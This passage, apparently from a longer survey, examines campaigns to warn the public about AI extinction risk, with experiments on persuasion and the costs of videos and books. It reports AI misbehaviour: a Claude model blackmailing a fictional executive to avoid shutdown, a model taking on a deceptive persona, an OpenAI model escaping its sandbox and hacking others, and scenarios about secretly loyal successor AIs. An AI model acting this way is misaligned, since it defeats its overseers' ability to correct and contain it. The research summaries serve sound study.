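Campaigners also argue that people have a right to know about serious risks that others impose on them, so somebody should tell the public about AI risk whether or not the public's response would help. A surgeon has to tell patients about the risks of an operation even if some of them will then make a bad choice. AI companies are exposing everyone to a danger that many researchers take seriously, and almost nobody has agreed to it.

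ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* accuses many people who knew of the danger of describing it differently to insiders and to everyone else for over a decade. One example it gives is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper about AI accidents that never mentions extinction, though two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had discussed it elsewhere. ControlAI also criticizes Open Philanthropy for trying to place "responsible" people in AI companies and governments. "At no point are citizens informed about the risks," it writes, or asked what to do about them.

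The 2016 paper is a weak example. It was written for engineers, who needed problems they could work on, and leaving out a disputed long-term danger is different from denying it. The criticism of Open Philanthropy is harder to answer, because a few trusted people were making choices that could affect everyone. Karnofsky, who led it, also asked his readers to spread the word, but he joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) had already criticized the study of existential risk from inside the field. They argued that its most influential approach rests on moral views most people do not share, and that its policy recommendations should therefore be subject to democratic decisions.

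If people have this right, it is a right to accurate information. A campaigner who tells people that AI will kill everyone, without adding that most experts think it probably won't, has told them only one side of a dispute. MIRI would answer that it is "simply telling the truth" as it knows it, and that it doesn't have to present views it thinks mistaken. That is reasonable for an advocate, but it means that no single advocate can satisfy the public's right to know. The right also would not cover instructions for making a dangerous AI, which are an information hazard, and it would not oblige anyone to listen.

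### When warnings become training data

The newest objection is that writing about hostile AI could help create it. Engineers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of machines that deceive their makers and resist shutdown, the model might learn that AIs behave this way. Novelists and film studios would then be partly to blame, as would the people who have posted warnings since the 1990s.

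In at least one documented case, a model picked up such a role. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that while Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's safety studies. Anthropic had published transcripts from that study, and they had probably ended up in the training text. The company needed extra training to remove the behavior. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He pointed out that much of the misbehavior researchers now see resembles what people predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may be finding only what they look for.

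In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

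The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some scenarios came from articles, and the added documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for these.

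| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios from articles | Misaligned choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the models choose misaligned actions less often, so what people write about AI seems to matter. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect on one set of questions and none on the other. Guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Adding examples of good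 behavior had a much larger effect. Many of these examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so the best-behaved model was also trained on many descriptions of what could go wrong.

The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on extra documents about bad behavior also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away, although similar documents added near the end of pretraining could do lasting harm. Their models were small and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for the much larger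 systems that companies sell.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied larger models at Anthropic. The company had found that Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations where an AI uses tools and acts on its own. In those situations, the model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and behave as it expected an AI in such a story would. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

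Researchers tried to change the model's expectations with text explaining the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and with fiction about AIs that behave well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. That cut its average rate of misbehavior on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

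The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), attributed the behavior entirely to fiction. Kutasov and colleagues had written only that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction, and they did not test this by removing the fiction from the training data. Their experiments show that better stories can improve behavior, which is weaker evidence about where the bad behavior came from than removing the fiction would have provided.

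People who write warnings have an obvious interest in playing down the objection that those warnings could be self-fulfilling, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has given the fullest reply. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model read fake documents describing how Claude cheats on tasks. The model cheated more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues found that differences of 25 points can survive post-training, which suggests that this reply is too confident. The project's other arguments are stronger, namely that one more essay is "a drop in the ocean" of training text and that a developer who worries about such essays can leave them out or add better ones.

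*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the choice of training text as a task for developers, while warning that experiments on it are expensive and error-prone. Writers can still take some simple precautions. It is safer to leave detailed accounts of how companies catch a misbehaving AI out of public essays, because they might help a later model avoid being caught. AI Futures Project reports one expert's view that texts about a particular named model are riskier than texts about AI in general, because a later version may identify with the character. Avoiding the subject entirely would achieve little, since decades of novels and films about hostile machines are already online. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article added that a capable AI could work out for itself why it should avoid being shut down, even if nobody had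 written a story about it.

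## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Campaigners assume that writing, talks and videos can inform people about the danger from AI. This is one of the easiest steps in their argument to test, because researchers can ask people the same question before and after they read an article. Their answers usually change, but it is much harder to find out whether the change lasts two months or leads them to act.

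### Articles and videos, before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the first such test in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch adults from Prolific. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people, each using one article or video, such as a CNN report on Hawking's warning or a 500-word explanation from Vox.

Participants answered the Observatory's open question about the three most likely causes of extinction before and after reading an article or watching a video. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as higher if AI moved up their list or appeared on it for the first time. This happened with 40% of participants on average, and with 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Fewer than one in ten had named AI the first time, so most of the 40% must have added it afterward. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction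 within a century also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were more effective than articles.

The main weakness is that everyone saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. The second list was no longer unprompted, because someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity knows what the researcher is interested in and may write "AI" because it is the first thing that comes to mind. The Observatory did not check how long the change lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

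In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each. An article in The Economist raised awareness in 52% of the participants who read it and Yudkowsky's TIME article in 48%, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist and TIME, but fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News, and the Observatory suggested that trusted sources persuade people more. The 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is only just larger than chance would explain. It may also be partly luck because it is the largest of the many gaps among the seven items.

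Yudkowsky's TIME article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. A second TIME article, by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4, so trust in the outlet can't explain the difference. Yudkowsky's article raised estimates in this small test even though some of his early readers had feared that his talk of airstrikes would put people off.

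### Tests with a comparison group

A better experiment randomly assigns some people to read a different text or nothing at all. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal version, with about 570 people in four polls. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

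In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. Counting only the rises, as the Observatory did, would have shown the arguments working on a fifth of participants but left out the 15% who lowered their estimates. The music argument was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, which suggests at least some of them were being polite or not reading closely.

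In an earlier round, participants saw counterarguments under each argument, and 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Forty people are too few to settle much, but campaigners can't expect their audience to hear only one side. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. A reader pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate.

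*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, run between January and May 2026. The researchers recruited Americans on Prolific, randomly assigned each to one of five reading packets, and analyzed 815 responses. Four packets gave neutral accounts of either language models or recommendation systems; two of these used language that made the systems sound human, such as "how they think", and two avoided it. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, excerpted three published articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

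Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether testing could make it safe. The Doomsday packet substantially changed the views of the 97 participants who read it. Human-sounding language made little or no difference. Critics such as Bender have argued that such language misleads the public. This result doesn't support their claim for a single session, but years of exposure could still have an effect.

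Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. This is a sensible way to measure how a text affects people who read it properly, but it provides little evidence about someone who sees the same article on a phone and stops after the second paragraph.

### Fear and hope

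One reader of the Observatory's first results did not want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The Observatory's author replied that people handle such emotions fairly well and have a right to know. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested whether fear is useful in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read nothing, and the others read either a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the danger, or one that moved from fear to hope.

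The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. It increased the share who rated the risk of extinction "extremely high" (on a scale from 1 to 7) from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most, but readers found it less credible than the hopeful article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. People who felt afraid were more likely to support such an agency, and so were people who thought regulation would work.

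The best tone may therefore depend on what a campaigner is asking for. But the study used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles could have produced the results. Johanna also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes a few chance findings likely.

### Jobs and children against extinction

These experiments measured people's beliefs, but most campaigners also want people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction are a poor way to prompt action. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. In October 2025 the team tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans.

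They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages and asked which would make the participant most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In all, participants saw each message about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times

A message scores above zero if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about extinction scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

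The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message excellent. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Extinction did worse than jobs in this test, but it may still have moved people to act. The test also used only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what someone could say about it. One badly chosen sentence can matter a lot, as when a single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

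Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they dismiss the message or cling harder to what they already believe. The second is a poor grasp of exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but a person who adds the first year's gain five times expects it to be only six times as large. Scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research may therefore feel unrealistic. The third is distance. People remember and care about information more easily when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

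They acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI. Other experiments only partly fit the first explanation. Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible, as the theory would predict, but it still raised their sense of the risk more than the other articles did. The Doomsday packet also changed minds. Perhaps people avoid the subject mainly by not clicking on articles about it, which someone paid to read an article can't easily do.

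Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the statements of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025. They then rose when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The third explanation would predict this rise, since any parent can imagine losing a child. But a burst of searches after a news story may not lead to any action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the threat to their jobs as a reason for political action.

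### The case for saying "extinction"

Trippenbach and colleagues single out the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as likely to trigger people's defenses. It is the title of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In the book's online supplement, Soares answers the general objection in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which gives four reasons for naming the danger.

Soares's first reason is honesty. When people argue about a problem they consider secondary, they tend to sound slightly wrong, so listeners decide that they are confused or hiding something. Second, he thinks the indirect approach is unnecessary, because elected officials have responded better to frank talk of superintelligence than to talk of deepfakes. Third, laws against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Finally, there may be too little time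 to spend many years leading people from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

Soares says that friends in policy work have spent years warning about chatbots that help terrorists, and that nothing they achieved would prevent superintelligence. Warnings about extinction have not achieved anything that would prevent it so far either. Soares's evidence comes mainly from private meetings, without a comparison group, and he and Yudkowsky admit that they are not experts in politics. The argument from honesty is stronger, but it applies only to people who privately consider harms other than extinction secondary. A campaigner who sincerely worries about both harms to children and extinction can start with children without misleading anyone.

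The two sides also want different results. Suppose a mother hears about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide and signs a petition for age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues would count her as mobilized, but she may never have heard of superintelligence, and age limits wouldn't stop it. Now suppose a man reads the book and concludes that AI will probably kill everyone, but doesn't contact any politician. He understands the danger, as Soares wants, but doesn't act on it. People like him seem to be common. In *NEW POLL*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of American voters think it likely that AI will drive humanity extinct, but only 6% list AI among their top two issues.

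Trippenbach and colleagues hope that the mother's petition will eventually help with the larger danger. Anger about chatbots and children could lead to laws requiring safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause. But they concede that a campaign might stop at parental controls, and that companies might dismiss it as a moral panic. Even if such laws pass, audits and liability would be much weaker measures than the worldwide halt that Soares wants.

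None of these studies fairly tested the message about jobs against the message about extinction. A fair test would give each message to a different group, then ask both groups months later whether they had contacted a politician and what they had asked for.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed it for another 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. He and Kestin polled the audience before and after, and wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both polls. Those 89 were already far more worried about AI than most people, and nearly half said they had heard "a great deal" about the subject or knew it at an expert level.

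The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
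|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

This pattern is not surprising, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Newcomers may also be more willing to defer to a confident speaker. The drop among experts comes from two people. There was no comparison group, and some audience members may have raised their estimates because they felt Soares expected it, although the poll was anonymous.

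Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, whereas the printed counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll seem to have lowered them. One possible reason for the difference is that Soares could reply. A reader of the AI Impacts results had suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether the original argument would become persuasive again.

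### An order of topics that worked

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentence wins or loses them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order that worked with all four groups:

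1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an AI misbehaved.
3. Future dangers, from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power to AI that threatens humanity by itself.
4. Specific measures, such as government testing, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports.

The first-round script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did, which was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Between the rounds, the public learned more about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked others and acted deceptively. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard it before,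 and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to them.

The new script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The second round also took place after weeks of further news. The incident is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the design can't prove it, and focus groups are too small to show how many Americans would react the same way.

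The order suggests that campaigners can start with everyday harms and move on to extinction, as long as they have a real event to connect the two. But another result favors Trippenbach and colleagues, since participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those measures may not need to mention extinction, but one who wants a worldwide halt probably does, because a halt would be hard to justify by any smaller danger.

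Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to remain free to regulate AI. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, chosen at random. Candidates who wanted to make companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt", since people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

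In the same survey, 70% of voters said companies should face penalties if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said so if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters took a rogue AI about as seriously as a danger to a child when they could picture what it had done, although the question named both harms and a blackout is far less severe than extinction.

### From saying to doing

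In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between saying that a message makes you want to sign a petition and actually signing one. In late 2024, they asked 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and randomly assigned them to read an invented politician's statement or nothing. The politician promised growth and new jobs in one statement, warned of job losses in another, and gave both sides in a third.

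Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, but it did not clearly make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about three points. Overall, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and about 3% of the sample did. Some who didn't follow through may have lost interest because the link came only at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not tell which statement each signer had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed the number of actual signatures.

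The ranking of themes from Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right if people exaggerate their willingness to act equally for every theme. But the share who say they would act is a very poor guide to how many will.

### From 1.6 million views to 40,000 people

Campaigners often report how many people saw a video. One that ControlAI paid a YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If it worked as well as the average item in the Observatory's first test, it would seem to have made

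1,600,000 × 0.40 = 640,000 people

aware of the risk. But participants in that test watched the whole video and answered a minute later. To estimate how many YouTube viewers would still name AI months afterward, suppose that:

- half of the views come from different American adults, and the rest from repeat viewers, children and people abroad (800,000 left);
- half of those adults watch long enough to hear the argument (400,000 left);
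- the true effect on them is 20% rather than 40%, because some participants in the test named AI only because they had just heard about it (80,000 left);
- half of the people it affects still name AI a few months later (40,000 left).

1,600,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 40,000 people

That is a sixteenth of the first figure, and about 0.015% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Raising awareness by one percentage point, which is still too small a change for a poll of 300 people to detect, would take almost 70 such videos with no overlap between their audiences.

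All of these figures except the number of views and the 40% are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. It ranges from zero if nobody remembers to 80,000 if everybody does. The calculation also leaves out viewers who tell their friends or join a campaign. A group like PauseAI, which is looking for organizers, might consider a video successful if it recruited fifty of them.

### How long the change lasts

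Only Battiston and colleagues followed up with their participants. They questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later, and the four groups no longer differed in how many wanted politicians to intervene. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the presidency and the German government had fallen, which may have made people forget a short statement about AI.

This does not prove the effect had disappeared. If the four groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between any two was about five points. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect that was still 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one that had fallen by half, roughly the decline the Observatory expected.

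Battiston and colleagues, whose statements contained few facts, note that the effect of a message tends to fade sooner if it only brings an idea to mind than if it teaches people something new. By that reasoning, an explanation of why an AI might resist shutdown could influence people for longer than a politician's speech about jobs, and a story like the Hugging Face incident might influence them for longer still. Researchers could test this by asking participants the same questions again a few months after they read a warning about extinction, but none of these experiments did so.

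## Campaigns for a mass audience, 2025 and 2026

None of the experiments showed that a warning about extinction has a lasting effect, but by 2025 several groups were spending millions of dollars on such warnings. They published a book, collected signatures from celebrities and trade unions, paid YouTube creators and bought advertisements. Most of them had spent the previous decade talking to experts and had little experience with other audiences.

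### A bestseller about extinction

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, on 16 September 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI (2025) repeated this claim in an appeal for donations that December. The reasoning is the same as in MIRI's other writing, but the middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that trained it. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for the disaster and call for an international treaty to prevent it.

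*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers. About 5,000 people had ordered it before publication. MIRI (2026) later told supporters that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list, so the ranking partly reflects MIRI's ability to mobilize people who already agreed with it. Yudkowsky and Soares probably reached more newcomers through their interviews, which included CNN, NPR and the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. MIRI counts millions of views for these appearances. It also reports that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

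Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, in an endorsement on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, called it "sober but highly readable". Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also praised it, as did the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Adam Becker, reviewing it for The Atlantic, thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but had made no scientific case. One of MIRI's critics responded to its appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, by quoting Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine. Collier found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work but less coherent. She also complained that much of the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008 without settling the question,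 and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, focused more on MIRI's bet that the public is tired of careful language and might respond to somebody who speaks plainly. Moderate advocates believe that careful language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. Alexander noticed that each side sincerely holds the view it also considers better public relations.

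MIRI has some signs that the effort succeeded. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that members of Congress told MIRI the book had affected their thinking, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. MIRI's staff also found that strangers knew more about the subject than before. But strangers could have heard about AI from many other sources that year, and in December 2025 MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

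### Signatures from left and right

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, which required nothing of them, but they did not sign this call to ban what they were trying to build.

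*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March with a longer list of priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge" and making AI companies accountable. More than 40 organizations endorsed it, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Washington Post that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

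The Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried in April 2026, points out that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears. A teachers' union may care mainly about classrooms, and an actors' union about digital copies of its members. The breadth of the coalition is better evidence that AI has not yet become a partisan issue than that its members share those fears. Advocates had feared for a decade that a public campaign would make AI partisan, but these two campaigns attracted people from both parties.

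Signing a statement takes a minute, so it shows little about how much somebody cares. MIRI is seeking a stronger commitment with *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a planned demonstration in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI asks people to pledge to attend and promises that the march will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too. This condition addresses the fear of being one of only a few dozen marchers, but it also means that the march may never take place.

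### Creators who already have an audience

ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while an episode of the science program SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the Post that people now get much of their information from YouTube creators. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion and started a "digital media accelerator", which has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

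Other groups train creators. The Frame Fellowship brought about a dozen of them to Berkeley for eight weeks, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora, and another essay on LessWrong would probably not reach most of them. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a rival bootcamp whose approach was to post lots of TikToks and see which ones became popular.

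Creators also make their own editorial choices. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's research paper, but someone who saw only the title would not know that it happened in a test. Hank Green, SciShow's host, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions. A sponsor can pay to reach a creator's audience without the creator agreeing with its views, and viewers may trust the video more for that reason.

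The most successful of these videos came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It turned the *AI 2027* scenario into a film for its channel AI in Context, expecting between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reports 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million. The film cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out to about 11 cents per hour watched. The average viewer watched 29% of it. A second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got less than a third as many views.

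To see what that might buy, take the rough assumptions behind the earlier estimate for ControlAI's video, in which one view in forty produced an American who still named AI as an extinction risk months later. For the *AI 2027* film, this gives

8,900,000 / 40 ≈ 220,000 people, at a cost of about 70 cents each

At that price, raising awareness among American adults by one percentage point would cost about $2 million. But the one-in-forty figure is a guess, and few videos do this well. Messinger admits that 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches its films or whether they act differently afterward. She thinks an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour reading the group's website.

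Campaigners also had hopes for a cinema documentary, *The AI Doc*, released in late March 2026. MIRI asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend so that more theaters would show it. The film's trailer drew 5.8 million views on YouTube, but that is weak evidence of how many people watched the film itself. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that the film presents Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if their opinions deserved equal weight.

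### What a minute of attention costs

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare video channels the way charity evaluators compare malaria programs. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the value of the audience, where a person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1 and someone influential counts as much more. Qf measures how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost gives a score per dollar.

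Miles himself is a good example. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching him, at a cost of $1 million, and gave his audience a value of 12. His Qf is 1 by definition, and with a Qm of 1 as well, his score is

31,600,000 × 12 / $1,000,000 ≈ 380 per dollar

Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He also pointed out that the estimate left out his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, which would bring the total to as much as 143.7 million minutes. With his figures, the score is

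143,700,000 × 12 / $300,000 ≈ 5,700 per dollar

That is fifteen times as high, although nobody had changed their mind about the quality of his videos. The new figure is probably too high, because the $1 million included the value of Miles's unpaid time, according to Chen, and the $300,000 leaves out anything Computerphile spent. But a score that can change this much when one person checks the inputs is a poor basis for choosing between channels.

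The 12 is even less certain. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name a creator who covers AI safety, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people said they worked in the field because of him. These are good reasons to value his audience if the aim is to recruit researchers, but someone who wants to inform voters should value every adult citizen's attention about equally. The first calculation gives Miles only 32 minutes per dollar with a Qa of 1. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes per dollar.

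The formula also counts every minute as equally valuable, so 4 million people watching for an hour (240 million minutes) score higher than 100 million people watching for two minutes (200 million), other things being equal. Jeff Kaufman, a reader, would rather have the 100 million, because a video can put its most important points first. Abramovitch answered that nobody changes their career over a one-minute clip. When another reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and Miles got 7. For public awareness, Kaufman is probably closer to right, since a person has to learn only once that AI might cause extinction.

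Otto Barten estimated that the Existential Risk Observatory had lastingly changed the minds of about 1.8 million people through newspaper articles it wrote or prompted. He based this mostly on the newspapers' circulation and acknowledged that the number of views might be too high, since someone who buys a newspaper doesn't read every article in it.

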